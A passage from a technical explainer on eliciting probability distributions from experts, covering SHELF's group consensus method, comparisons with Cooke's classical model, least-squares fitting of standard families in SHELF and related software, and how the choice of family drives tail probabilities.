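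Changing the question makes haggling less convenient, but experts can still haggle over probabilities. The width of the agreed distribution is a better guide to whether they did. Oakley and colleagues say that a lack of consensus among the experts should make RIO more uncertain. In the earlier example, the two experts' distributions were centred on 10% and 30%. If both experts have good arguments, RIO should take seriously the values each favours. A narrow distribution around 20% would look like a haggled compromise, unless somebody can explain why the discussion made both original positions implausible.

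Comparing the agreed distribution with a linear pool of the private ones would therefore be a sensible routine check. It would take little extra work, because the experts have already given their private judgements and the SHELF software includes apps for both mathematical aggregation and RIO. The two distributions don't have to match, because the experts were meant to learn from the discussion. But if they differ a lot, the record should give the reason.

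Oakley and colleagues allow the pool to replace RIO if the experts have no obvious disagreement to investigate. They call a disagreement significant when one expert's upper quartile lies above another's upper plausible limit, or one's lower quartile lies below another's lower plausible limit. One expert then gives a probability of at least a quarter to values that the other has ruled out. Smaller differences may just be noise, because someone with a median of 10% might struggle to say why she didn't choose 13%.

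The remaining objection concerns the facilitator. O'Hagan describes her as acting "on behalf of RIO" when she challenges the group's judgements, and she has to feel that the final numbers are reasonable for such an observer. This role is uncomfortable because she is supposed to have no opinion about the quantity, yet if she decides what a rational person could believe, she can reject numbers until the group offers ones she likes.

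The facilitator challenges the experts' reasoning but leaves the numbers to them. She might say, "Three of you gave this at least a quarter in private. What would persuade RIO to go lower?" If the experts have an answer, they keep their number. This division of labour is fair, but outsiders can confirm that a facilitator kept to it only if somebody records the challenges. Oakley and colleagues reviewed two published cancer studies that reported a RIO distribution, one by Cope and colleagues and one by Ayers and colleagues. Neither included details of how the facilitators had guided the experts to it.

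### The Horizon 2035 workshop

The workshop on long-term conditions that O'Hagan ran in July 2014 shows how a group reaches a RIO distribution. It was part of Horizon 2035, a project that the Centre for Workforce Intelligence managed for the Department of Health. His account in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* changes some details of the workshop to illustrate the method more clearly, so it is better evidence about the procedure than about the health of older people.

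O'Hagan broke the number of long-term physical conditions among people aged 85 and over into parts:

number in 2035 = rate per person in 2012 × (1 + X/100) × population aged 85 and over in 2035

The five experts judged only X, the percentage change in the rate. They assumed "business as now", with no major change in policy or circumstances.

The software fitted several standard distributions to each expert's private judgements and displayed the best-fitting one. How well these fitted did not matter much, because their purpose was to start the discussion. The curves showed a wide range of initial opinions, but the experts finished discussing them relatively quickly.

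For the group round, O'Hagan switched from quartiles to probabilities, and the experts agreed on RIO's answers for three values of X. They gave a probability of 0.2 to a rise of more than 4%, the judgement he later thought looked too low. Only one of the five had privately put this probability below 0.25. The equally weighted average of their private probabilities therefore couldn't have been lower than 0.2, and would have been that low only if this expert had said zero and the other four exactly 0.25.

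That does not make it wrong, because RIO might have found the case for a small rise much stronger than the others, and equal weights would then have been a mistake. But the written record omits O'Hagan's challenge and the experts' reasons for keeping the figure, so readers cannot tell whether it came from a persuasive argument, groupthink or a bargain, even though this is where the difference mattered most.

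The software then fitted distributions to the three group probabilities. The usual families have only two adjustable parameters, so they generally cannot match three probabilities exactly. The group therefore had to decide which imperfect fit RIO would accept. The experts rejected a Student-t distribution because it is symmetric and their judgements were skewed.

The experts accepted a log-normal distribution shifted to start at −2%. This means that X + 2 has a log-normal distribution, so the curve climbs from −2% to a peak and has a long tail to the right. The distribution therefore rules out a fall of more than 2%. The experts had not made that judgement when they gave their three probabilities, but they saw that the distribution implied it and decided that RIO could ignore such a fall.

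RIO also helped with a question that a pooling formula cannot answer. The same workshop also produced distributions for people aged 40 to 65 and for those under 18, and the analysts needed to know whether the three changes were related. The experts judged that RIO would consider them independent because the age groups were so far apart. With a pooling formula, the client or facilitator would have had to assume independence themselves. This judgement is open to doubt, since a better treatment for diabetes could affect all three groups, but it came from people who knew the subject. For the ages in between, the project fitted a quadratic curve through the three results.

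### SHELF and the classical model on the same questions

Williams and colleagues used both methods in one elicitation in March 2019 to help plan a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. They needed distributions for five probabilities. Two were the chances that the existing criteria would diagnose a patient at the start of the trial and, if not, six months later. The other three were the chances that the new test would be positive for patients diagnosed at the start, patients diagnosed after six months, and patients not diagnosed at all.

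Three consultants in neurology and neurophysiology took part. All had worked on the new test, and two had helped write the trial's funding application. They first answered ten seed questions privately and remotely. Six of the questions were about percentages, and four were about a number of patients out of 100,000. The researchers combined these answers twice, once with equal weights and once with the classical model. The experts then met, discussed the same ten questions and agreed on group answers using SHELF.

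The trial had no results yet, so the comparison uses the ten seed questions. The researchers predicted each answer using weights from the other nine, to avoid testing the classical model on the questions that had set its weights. They scored the distributions by squared error, logarithmic score and quadratic score. The squared error is the squared distance from the median to the true answer, and the logarithmic score is −ln f(r), where f(r) is the density at the true answer r. Lower is better for both. The quadratic score is 2·f(r) minus the integral of f², and higher is better.

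| | SHELF | Classical model | Equal weights | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 18.8 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 2,939.8 | 26.9 | 24.7 |
| Logarithmic score | 34.9 | 36.3 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 40.2 |
| Quadratic score | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

SHELF did best on two of the three scores, and the classical model did best on the third. Both beat every individual expert on all three. Equal weights beat every expert on two scores, but Expert 3 had a slightly lower squared error. Williams and colleagues conclude that there is some evidence in SHELF's favour, and recommend it where the experts can spare the time.

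The scores in the table are less decisive than they look, because squared errors depend heavily on units. An error of 50 patients in 100,000 adds 2,500 to a score, while an error of 5 percentage points adds 25. Expert 1's huge score probably comes from the four questions about patients per 100,000, on which that expert's answers differed sharply from the others'. The researchers suspect that the change of scale caused the difference. The experts' views on these questions moved closer together in the meeting.

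SHELF also had the advantage of a second attempt. The experts had already thought about every question once, and this time facilitators explained what the questions meant, which the experts said was useful. The classical model was applied to their first answers. Correcting misunderstandings is a benefit of meeting, but experts could meet, correct their answers privately and still have them combined with Cooke's formula. The study cannot show whether agreeing on a single distribution added anything beyond those corrections.

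Ten questions give little basis for the classical model's weights. With all ten, Expert 1 got no weight, while Experts 2 and 3 got 0.52 and 0.48. Without the four questions about patients per 100,000, the weights would have been 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29, giving Expert 1 the most influence on the panel. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration.

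SHELF's distributions were also generally narrower than the pooled ones. The discussion may have given the experts good reason to be more certain, or it may have made them overconfident. Ten questions are too few to tell which, especially with three people who all had an interest in the new test.

The five distributions for the trial itself show how each method handles disagreement among the experts. Equal weighting produced a distribution with two humps for each of the three probabilities about the new test. For patients diagnosed after six months, it made values near 0.8 and 1 quite likely but values near 0.9 unlikely, and the researchers could think of no plausible reason for such a gap. The SHELF group agreed on distributions with a single hump.

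For the two probabilities about the existing criteria, the group considered published data on how those criteria perform, then put more probability on low values than the individual experts had. The group's distributions still peaked in regions that experts had already thought likely. A linear pool cannot give low values more probability than every expert did, whatever the weights, because its probability for any range lies between the experts' lowest and highest.

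## How software fits a standard distribution

The analyst has a few points on a cumulative distribution function (CDF), taken from one expert's judgements or from judgements a group agreed on. The software must find a curve from a standard family that passes through or close to these points.

Call the points (x₁, p₁), (x₂, p₂) and so on up to (xₙ, pₙ), where each p is the stated probability that the quantity is at or below the matching x. The chosen family has a CDF F(x; θ), where θ stands for its parameters, such as the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. The software looks for the parameters that make

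S(θ) = w₁·[p₁ − F(x₁; θ)]² + w₂·[p₂ − F(x₂; θ)]² + … + wₙ·[pₙ − F(xₙ; θ)]²

as small as possible. This is the least-squares criterion. Each bracket holds the gap between the probability the expert stated at a value and the probability the curve gives there. Because of the squaring, one gap of 0.10 counts as much as four gaps of 0.05, so the fit tends to avoid a single large miss. The weights w usually all equal 1, but an analyst can raise the weight of a judgement the expert feels surer about.

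*A web-based tool for eliciting probability distributions from experts* (Morris, Oakley and Crowe, 2013) gives the fitting criterion for an expert who has provided quartiles for a proportion. The software tries different values of the beta distribution's two parameters until the cumulative probabilities at the expert's three quartiles are, taken together, as close as possible to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

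The gaps are differences in probability, so the fitted curve is the same whether the expert thinks in days or weeks. A program could instead compare the stated quantiles with the fitted ones, but this would generally give a somewhat different curve.

### Two points fit exactly, three usually don't

Suppose an expert has given only two points and the analyst has chosen the normal family. Let z₁ and z₂ be the quantiles of the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) for the probabilities p₁ and p₂. A normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s passes through both points if

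x₁ = m + z₁·s

x₂ = m + z₂·s

With two equations and two unknowns, the solution is

s = (x₂ − x₁)/(z₂ − z₁)

m = x₁ − z₁·s

Exactly one normal distribution passes through two elicited quantiles, as long as the larger value has the larger probability, so the sum of squared gaps between the distribution and the expert's judgements is zero. Simple formulas give this distribution, and they also give a log-normal distribution if the analyst first takes logarithms of the two values. A gamma distribution has no such formula, but software can find one that passes through any two positive quantiles. A perfect fit to two points is therefore no evidence in favour of a family of distributions.

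A distribution with two parameters usually cannot match three points exactly. If the expert gives quartiles, a normal distribution can match all three only when the median lies exactly halfway between the lower and upper quartiles. A log-normal that starts at zero can match them only when the median is the square root of the product of the lower and upper quartiles. Experts have no reason to pick numbers that satisfy either condition, so some misfit is expected. A large misfit suggests that the family has the wrong shape.

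### A worked example

SHELF's help page, *Fit distributions to elicited probabilities*, gives the example of an expert whose quartiles are 20, 30 and 50 for a quantity that cannot be negative. The quantity could be a waiting time in days. Her upper quartile is twice as far from the median as her lower quartile, so her belief is skewed towards high values.

A normal distribution through the two outer quartiles is easy to find by hand. The standard normal quantiles for 0.25 and 0.75 are −0.6745 and 0.6745, which gives

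s = (50 − 20)/1.349 = 22.2

m = 20 + 0.6745 × 22.2 = 35

This curve gives values up to 30 a probability of Φ((30 − 35)/22.2) = Φ(−0.225) = 0.41, where Φ is the standard normal CDF. The expert said 0.5. The curve also gives some probability to negative waiting times.

For the log-normal, the logarithms of 20 and 50 are 2.996 and 3.912, so

log standard deviation = (3.912 − 2.996)/1.349 = 0.679

log mean = (2.996 + 3.912)/2 = 3.454

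The logarithm of 30 is 3.401, and Φ((3.401 − 3.454)/0.679) = Φ(−0.078) = 0.47. This differs from 0.5 by 0.03, about a third of the difference for the normal distribution.

Both of these curves match the outer quartiles exactly and put all the error on the median. Least squares can find a better fit by spreading the error out. The normal curve, for example, has a gap of 0.089 at the median. Narrowing that gap by 0.01 reduces the sum of squares by about 0.0017. If this opened gaps of 0.01 at both outer quartiles, they would add only 0.0002. Narrowing the median gap continues to improve the fit until the next small step would add as much to the sum at the quartiles as it removes at the median.

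The fitted normal distribution has a mean of 32.9 and a standard deviation of 23.0. The fitted log-normal has a log mean of 3.431 and a log standard deviation of 0.682.

| | Probability up to 20 | Up to 30 | Up to 50 | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | |
| Normal through outer quartiles | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.0079 |
| Least-squares normal | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.0044 |
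| Log-normal through outer quartiles | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.0010 |
| Least-squares log-normal | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.0005 |

The least-squares curves now miss all three judgements. This hardly matters for the log-normal, whose quartiles are 19.5, 30.9 and 49.0, because few experts could say why they prefer 20, 30 and 50. The normal's quartiles are 17.3, 32.9 and 48.4. An expert might well object to those, because the normal puts the lower and upper quartiles the same distance from the median, while she put the upper quartile twice as far from it as the lower.

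Weights change how the error is spread across the quartiles. If the analyst gives the median four times the weight of each outer quartile, the normal's three probabilities become about 0.31, 0.48 and 0.79. The median is now nearly right, but the curve gives a 31% chance of a wait of up to 20 days, where the expert said 25%. No choice of weights can make a symmetric distribution skewed, so choosing a better family helps more here than adjusting the weights.

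### What SHELF's software does

SHELF's software is a package for R, a free programming language for statistics. Its function fitdist takes the experts' points and fits every family of distributions that suits them. The source code of *Fit distributions to elicited probabilities*, from September 2024, is public. Oakley's *SHELF* (2026) reached version 1.13.0 in April 2026, and R-universe's change log (2026) lists no changes to fitdist between the two.

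The function first checks the input. It stops with an error if a probability is below 0 or above 1, or if a stated value lies outside the limits the user set for the quantity. It then drops any point whose probability is 0 or 1. A normal distribution never reaches either probability at a finite value, so the formulas that come next would produce infinite numbers.

According to SHELF's help page, a user who judges that the quantity cannot be below some value should enter that value with a probability of 0. But the code discards that point before fitting, so the curve is the same as it would be without it. It is better to impose such judgements through the limits, as a comment in the code advises.

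At least one of the remaining points must have a probability below 0.4, and at least one must have a probability above 0.6. Quartiles and tertiles both satisfy this rule. It rightly excludes a set of judgements with values only for 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, because three points so close to the middle contain little information about how widely the expert's belief is spread. The code also needs these outer points to estimate the 40% and 60% quantiles, which it does by drawing straight lines between neighbouring points. The values must also rise from each point to the next, and the probabilities must not fall.

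**Choosing where to start.** There is no general formula for the least-squares parameters, so the function has to search for them, and it needs a starting guess. For the normal it uses the two-point solution through the lowest and highest remaining points. With quartiles of 20, 30 and 50, it therefore starts from the hand-calculated mean of 35 and standard deviation of 22.2. (The help page describes a different rule, which would start from 30 and 24.)

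The search for the log-normal fit starts from the hand-calculated log mean of 3.454, but from a log standard deviation of only 0.28. This figure is too low because the code divides the distance between the logarithms of the estimated 40% and 60% quantiles by 1.35, the divisor for quartiles, instead of about 0.51. A poor starting guess is usually harmless, and here the search should still reach 0.682.

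R's general-purpose routine optim tries nearby parameter values, moves towards those with a smaller sum of squares, and stops when further moves barely reduce it. The code makes optim search over the logarithm of the standard deviation, which prevents it from trying a negative standard deviation. A search like this can in principle stop at parameters that fit better than their neighbours but are not the best overall. This is unlikely with three points and two parameters, and an analyst can easily check by comparing the fitted probabilities with the stated ones.

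The skew-normal takes more care to fit. It is a normal distribution with a third parameter, the slant, that skews it to one side. The code first fixes the slant at each of 15 values from −20 to 20 and finds the best location and scale for each. It then starts from the best of the 15 results and searches over all three parameters together.

**The ten families.** Which families the function fits depends on the limits that the user has entered.

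| Limits entered | Families added |
|---|---|
| None needed | Normal, Student-t, skew-normal |
| Lower limit | Gamma, log-normal, log-t |
| Upper limit | Mirror gamma, mirror log-normal, mirror log-t |
| Both limits | Beta |

The Student-t's degrees of freedom determine how heavy its tails are. The software sets them to 3 unless the user changes the number, and fits only the other two parameters. The log-t is related to the Student-t as the log-normal is to the normal. To fit a mirror family, the function subtracts each value from the upper limit and fits the ordinary version to the results, which puts the long tail on the left instead of the right. SHELF has included the mirror families since 2021 and the skew-normal since 2024.

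In the waiting-time example there is a lower limit of 0 and no upper limit, so the function fits six families.

The limits can change the fit a great deal because they set where a bounded family begins or ends. They are not elicited points, so a curve does not score better for passing near them. Suppose the expert's plausible range for the waiting time started at 10 days, and the analyst entered 10 as the lower limit instead of 0. The log-normal would then describe the wait beyond 10 days, which has quartiles of 10, 20 and 40 days. Since 20 is the square root of 10 × 40, the fitted curve would pass through all three quartiles, and the sum of squares would fall to zero.

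The new lower limit makes waits of under 10 days impossible, but the expert said only that she would be very surprised by one. By moving the limit, the analyst has in effect added a third parameter to the log-normal and tuned it until the fit was perfect. The log standard deviation has also risen from 0.68 to 1.03, which changes the curve's shape above the upper quartile. Limits should come from what is possible, such as a percentage being between 0 and 100, or from a bound that the experts have explicitly accepted as absolute, rather than from a search for a better fit.

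When there are too few points, meaning that no probability is below 0.4 or none is above 0.6, the function fits a one-parameter exponential distribution. It fits an exponential measured from the lower limit, a mirrored one measured from the upper limit, or both, depending on which limits the user has entered. If the user has entered no limits, it fits nothing. According to R-universe, this option was added in 2023, mainly for roulette exercises in which an expert puts all her counters in two neighbouring bins.

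The fitted distribution can be far from what such an expert believes. Suppose she places half her counters between 10 and 20 and half between 20 and 30, with a lower limit of 0. The only cumulative probability strictly between 0 and 1 is 0.5, at 20. The exponential through that point gives a 29% chance to values below 10 and a 35% chance to values above 30, so nearly two thirds of its probability is in bins she left empty. Raising the lower limit to 10 removes the probability below 10 but still leaves 25% above 30. A facilitator who notices this fallback should split the two bins into narrower ones and ask the expert to place her counters again.

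The function reports the sum of squared differences for every family and labels the family with the smallest sum as the best fit. If several experts have given judgements, it does this separately for each of them.

For quartiles of 20, 30 and 50, the log-t fits best, with a sum of about 0.00052, compared with 0.00053 for the log-normal. No expert's judgements are precise enough to make this difference meaningful, but the two distributions have very different tails. A user who does not want heavy tails by default can set the function to exclude the log-t and its mirror image, in which case the log-normal fits best.

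A family with three parameters has an advantage when there are only three judgements, because it can often match them all. According to a warning on the same SHELF help page, the skew-normal is then likely to rank first for fit. It does not in the waiting-time example, because the expert's upper quartile is twice as far from the median as the lower quartile, and a skew-normal's ratio is at most about 1.3. But the skew-normal would fit quartiles of 20, 30 and 42 perfectly, which would be no more impressive than a normal distribution matching two judgements.

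With only two judgements, every two-parameter family fits perfectly, so the ranking depends on where each search stopped. Another SHELF function, for judgements about how much a population varies, fits distributions to two points. Oakley explains in the package's manual that it reports no best fit for this reason. The general function reports one even with two judgements.

The score is therefore useful for ruling out families but a poor guide to choosing among the rest. In an example from SHELF's introductory guide, two experts agree on quartiles of 25%, 30% and 40% for a candidate's share of the vote. The log-t has the smallest error of the families the guide considers, which do not include the skew-normal. But SHELF suggests that the experts might prefer the beta, because a share of the vote has to lie between 0% and 100%. The beta gives a probability of 0.283 to a share below 25%, instead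 of the 0.25 that the experts agreed on. They may reasonably accept this error to keep the distribution within the limits, provided somebody shows them the figure.

### The same fit in a web browser

Facilitators who don't want to use R can use MATCH, a free website that sends experts' answers to SHELF's code on a server and displays the fitted curve. Morris and colleagues built it mainly to let people hold elicitations remotely. The facilitator shares a link, and everyone who opens it can see and change the same graph during a call. The site also stores each input with its arrival time, so the facilitator can replay the session alongside a sound recording.

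Experts can use the quartile, tertile or roulette method, give three probabilities, or give a median and two probabilities. In the experience of Morris and colleagues, users tend to find roulette easiest. With every method, the server converts the answers into points on a CDF and fits a distribution to them by least squares.

However, MATCH uses an earlier version of the SHELF code and offers only six families: normal, Student-t, beta, gamma, log-normal and log-t. Of these, only the beta can be clearly skewed to the left. An expert who thinks a machine will probably last about as long as its design life, but might fail much sooner, would have to use the beta or accept a poor fit.

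Users also have to start by entering a lower and an upper limit. MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool* instructs them to make this range as small as possible while being certain that the quantity lies within it. This standard is stricter than SHELF's plausible range, and it is necessary for the beta distribution, which gives no probability to values beyond the limits. A facilitator used to SHELF's wording could easily enter a range that is too narrow.

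### Matching a mean and a standard deviation

Moment matching avoids the search altogether. The expert supplies a mean and a standard deviation, and a formula gives the member of the family that has them. For a beta distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the analyst calculates

k = μ·(1 − μ)/σ² − 1

and the parameters are a = μ·k and b = (1 − μ)·k.

In *bayprior*, an R package for clinical trials, Penn (2026) gives the example of an expert who expects 35% of patients to respond to a treatment, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Here k is 0.35 × 0.65/0.01 − 1 = 21.75, so a is about 7.6 and b about 14.1. Under the resulting distribution, there is a 95% probability that the response rate is between 17% and 56%.

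Fitting a distribution to a mean and standard deviation is exact and takes seconds, but experts find these numbers hard to judge, which is why Morris and colleagues left means and variances out of MATCH. A mean and standard deviation also contain no information about skew, so the shape comes entirely from the family the analyst picks.

Fitting a distribution directly to the expert's quartiles avoids an error that can arise from converting them into a mean and standard deviation first and then matching those. In the waiting-time example, the normal distribution through the outer quartiles has a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 22.2. A log-normal with the same mean and standard deviation has a log mean of 3.386 and a log standard deviation of 0.582. It gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.51 and 0.82 at the expert's three quartiles. The first two match closely, but the log-normal gives an 18%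 chance of a wait over 50 days, where the expert gave 25%.

The package can also fit distributions numerically to quantiles the expert states. Penn notes that this can accommodate lopsided beliefs that moment matching misses. In one example, the expert gives a 25% chance that the response rate is below 20%, 60% that it is below 35% and 80% that it is below 50%. The package covers six families of distributions, including the exponential and the Weibull, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of parts. It does not include the Student-t or the skew-normal.

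Most of bayprior deals with what happens after the fit, such as comparing the fitted distribution with a trial's results and producing a report for regulators. When 18 of 40 patients respond, a rate of 45%, the package calculates that results at least this far from the expert's 35% would occur about 43% of the time if her distribution were right, so it reports no conflict. This check is useful to a regulator, but it doesn't show whether the distribution matches the expert's judgements. A badly fitted distribution could agree with the results by luck, and an accurate fit could conflict with them because the expert was wrong.

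### When the expert knows about something else

All these methods assume the expert can make judgements about the quantity itself. A doctor may have a good idea how many of the next 100 patients would recover on a low dose of a drug and on a high dose, but no opinion about the slope of the equation that links dose to recovery. The statistician still needs a prior distribution for that slope, to describe what people believe about it before the trial's data arrive.

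The Python package *elicito* (Bockting and Bürkner, 2025) handles this by simulation. It starts with a trial prior for the slope and the model's other parameters. It draws many sets of parameters from that prior, uses the model to simulate patients for each set, and calculates the same summaries that the doctor gave, such as the quartiles for the number who recover. It then measures how far the simulated summaries are from hers, adjusts the prior slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats these steps until the difference stops shrinking. It adjusts the prior by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks.

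Much like least squares, elicito minimises a weighted sum of differences, but the user can choose a different measure of difference for each kind of judgement. Users can also have a neural network learn the prior's shape instead of using a standard family. The parameters are then the network's many weights, so users cannot learn much by inspecting them.

SHELF can fit distributions to quartiles of 20, 30 and 50 almost at once because it calculates each family's CDF directly. Simulation would reach the same answer more slowly, and is worthwhile only when the expert's knowledge relates indirectly to the model's parameters.

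That distance also creates a problem, because many different priors may fit the same judgements equally well. Suppose a doctor says only that the next patient has a 30% chance of responding. A beta distribution for the response rate with a = 3 and b = 7 implies this, and so does one with a = 30 and b = 70. But the first puts the rate anywhere from about 7% to 60%, while the second keeps it close to 30%. A program that reports one of them with an error of zero doesn't show that the other fits just as well.

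Bockting and Bürkner recommend running the search several times from different starting points and showing the expert the resulting range of priors. If she finds some of them implausible, her judgements so far do not determine the distribution, and the analyst should ask her for more. They also advise comparing the simulated summaries with the expert's own numbers in their original units, since it is hard to tell whether a total error of, say, 0.02 is small enough to ignore.

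An expert might also find it easier to give examples than quantiles. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* proposes that she name several possible values and say how plausible each one is. The software then fits a distribution whose density at those values matches her answers as closely as possible. Experts find densities hard to judge, but the paper calculates that, for the families of distributions it considers, using her plausibilities improves on using the examples alone until her typical error reaches about 60% of the true density. The calculation assumes that she picks her examples at random from the distribution that describes her belief, which a person asked for a few typical values is unlikely to do.

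## What the chosen family adds between and beyond the stated points

The expert who gave quartiles of 20, 30 and 50 days for a waiting time did not say how her probability is spread between and beyond those values. She might think 49 days much more likely than 31, or that a wait of more than 50 days would hardly ever exceed 55. Her quartiles specify only that each of the four ranges holds a quarter of her probability. Infinitely many distributions satisfy this, so a perfect fit does not show that the analyst chose the right family.

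The choice of family matters much less between the stated points than beyond them. A CDF never falls, so any curve through her quartiles must put the probability of a wait of up to 40 days between 0.5 and 0.75. Above 50 days, the curve only has to rise from 0.75 to 1 eventually, which could happen by 60 days or by 6,000.

### What each family assumes

| Family | Possible values | Skew | Upper tail |
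|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Any number | None | Thin |
| Student-t | Any number | None | Fat |
| Gamma | Above a lower limit | To the right | Thin, but thicker than the normal's |
| Log-normal | Above a lower limit | To the right | Intermediate |
| Beta | Between two limits | Either way, or none | Ends at the upper limit |

The terms "thin", "intermediate" and "fat" tail follow Wagner and Weitzman (2018), *Potentially large equilibrium climate sensitivity tail uncertainty*. In a thin tail, the density falls at least as fast as e^(−λx) for some positive λ. In a fat tail, it falls no faster than a power of x, such as 1/x⁴. An intermediate tail lies between the two. Under a normal distribution, which has thin tails, a value more than four standard deviations above the mean is about 700 times less likely than one more than two above it. A Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, SHELF's default,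 has fat tails. Far out in its tail, doubling a threshold's distance from the centre makes a value beyond it only about eight times less likely.

These families also nearly always have a single peak, though a beta can instead peak at both ends. An expert who expects a patient to be seen at either this month's clinic or next month's has a belief with two peaks. Her quartiles would not reveal this, and a fitted gamma or log-normal would have only one peak, at a point set by its formula.

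Choosing a symmetric family adds an assumption, even when the choice is meant to be neutral. Colman (2024), in *Prior distributions for Bayesian inference about extremes*, asked an offshore engineer, Rod Rainey, about extreme waves in the Gulf of Alaska. Rainey deliberately gave symmetric judgements because he saw no reason to skew them either way and thought a lopsided distribution would imply more knowledge than he had. But symmetry implies that a wave three metres above the central estimate is exactly as likely as one three metres below.

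Other experts may not realise that they have a choice. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* reports that some feel a symmetric distribution is "required" because their statistical training repeatedly used normal ones. An analyst who announces a normal distribution in advance may therefore change the experts' judgements as well as the curve fitted to them.

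### The waiting time under five families

SHELF's software can fit all the families below to quartiles of 20, 30 and 50 days. The figures come from the least-squares fit in each family, with a lower limit of 0 for the last three.

| Family | Below 0 days | Up to 40 days | Over 100 days | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 62% | 0.2% | 86 days |
| Student-t | 10% | 63% | 2.2% | 124 days |
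| Gamma | 0% | 64% | 2.0% | 113 days |
| Log-normal | 0% | 65% | 4.3% | 151 days |
| Log-t | 0% | 65% | 7.3% | 476 days |

At 40 days, between two of the expert's points, the five families give probabilities that differ by up to three percentage points, and nobody could elicit a probability more precisely than that. At 100 days, the highest of the five probabilities is about forty times the lowest.

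The normal and the Student-t are easy to reject. Each puts 8% or more of its probability on negative waits, which are impossible, and misses the stated median by nearly 5 percentage points. These arguments don't help to choose between the log-normal and the log-t, although the log-t's 99% quantile is more than three times the log-normal's.

Adding an upper limit would not avoid the problem. If the analyst set an upper limit of 120 days and chose a beta distribution, the 99% quantile would have to be below 120, even if the expert thought longer waits were possible.

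### Judgements that cannot separate a normal from a Cauchy

Asking the expert for more points may not settle the tail. Gosling (2018) gives an example in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*. An expert states quartiles of −0.6745, 0 and 0.6745, which match those of the standard normal distribution. She also accepts that her density has a single peak, and the quartiles suggest that it is symmetric.

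Gosling draws three curves that pass exactly through the expert's points: a normal, a Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom, and a Cauchy, which is a Student-t with 1 degree of freedom. Their 99% quantiles are about 2.3, 3.1 and 21.5. The Cauchy's tails are so fat that it has no mean, so if an analyst simulates values from it, their average never settles down.

The facilitator then asks for the expert's 10% and 90% quantiles. She gives −1.2816 and 1.2816, which again match the standard normal. If these figures were exact, they would rule out the Cauchy distribution with her quartiles, under which the chance of a value above 1.2816 is 15% rather than her 10%.

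But experts' figures are not exact. Gosling supposes that the value the expert calls her 90% quantile might really be her 87.5% or 92.5% quantile, and that she can state values only to within 0.05. Each of her five points then becomes a small box, and any curve that passes through all five boxes is compatible with her judgements. He concludes that practically any symmetric distribution with a single peak could still fit.

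This is only just true for the Cauchy. The Cauchy that shares her quartiles misses the outer boxes, but a narrower one, with a 99% quantile of about 17, passes through all five. If the narrower one is her real belief, she stated her quartiles slightly too far apart and her outer quantiles slightly too close together, with both errors nearly as large as the tolerance allows. The second error is the usual one, since experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Gosling also points out that her imprecision probably grows towards the tails, which would make the outer boxes larger and the Cauchy easier to fit.

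Of the two surviving curves, the normal gives a value above 3 a probability of 0.13%, while the narrower Cauchy gives it nearly 6%. Few experts believe in anything as extreme as a Cauchy, so the example is best read as showing the limit of what five ordinary judgements can exclude. A Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom is a more realistic alternative to the normal, and the two are even harder to distinguish with five judgements.

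### The same problem in climate science

An estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, shows how much can depend on the tail. In 2018 Cox and colleagues estimated it at 2.8°C, with a 66% chance that it was between 2.2°C and 3.4°C and a less than 1% chance that it was above 4.5°C. Their figures came from climate models and temperature records rather than elicitation, but Wagner and Weitzman faced the same task as an analyst with a few elicited points. They accepted the central estimate and the 66% range, and asked what other families would imply.

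With a normal distribution, the chance of more than 4.5°C is 0.34%. With a log-normal that has the same median and 66% range, it is 1.82%. With a Pareto distribution, which has a fat tail, it is 13.95%, about forty times the chance with the normal.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the tail, because the three curves agree only on the total probability between 2.2°C and 3.4°C. The normal puts 17% above 3.4°C, while the Pareto puts about 30% there, partly because it cannot go below 2.16°C and so has almost no probability below 2.2°C. Wagner and Weitzman also report a stricter version, in which every curve has its median at 2.8°C and 33% of its probability between 2.8°C and 3.4°C. The chance of more than 4.5°C still varies about tenfold across the three curves, at 0.34%, 0.99% and 3.58%.

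### When the tail matters

A client can ignore most of this if the decision depends on the middle of the distribution. Suppose a hospital will open an extra clinic if the chance of a wait over 60 days is more than 10%. That chance is between 12% and 17% under all five families in the waiting-time table, so the hospital should open the clinic whichever family the analyst chooses.

The family matters far more when rare outcomes cause very large losses, as with dikes, oil rigs or insurance. Even the average can depend on the tail, since a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss may be a large part of the total. *A tale of tails* (2011) tested this with an economic model of climate change, which estimates the damage done by emitting an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Changing only the shape of the tail of the distribution for climate sensitivity raised the average damage by 29–85%.

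Many elicited distributions serve as priors, and a prior's tail usually makes little difference when there are plenty of later measurements. According to Gosling, the tail does matter when no data arrive or when the data are far from what the expert expected.

His normal distribution and the Cauchy that shares its quartiles illustrate the second exception. Suppose we take one measurement with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. If the measurement is 1, the updated mean is 0.50 with the normal prior and about 0.43 with the Cauchy, so the choice hardly matters. If the measurement is 10, the normal prior gives an updated mean of 5, which is very unlikely under both the expert's distribution and the measurement error. The Cauchy gives about 9.8, because its fat tail allows for the possibility that the expert was wrong. Choosing a normal for convenience therefore also determines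 how much surprising data will change the expert's opinion.

### Leaving the shape open

Analysts can avoid choosing a family. The review *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) traces one such method to 1969, when Schlaifer had experts draw their densities by hand. But the expert must then judge the height of the curve everywhere, which asking for a few quantiles was meant to avoid.

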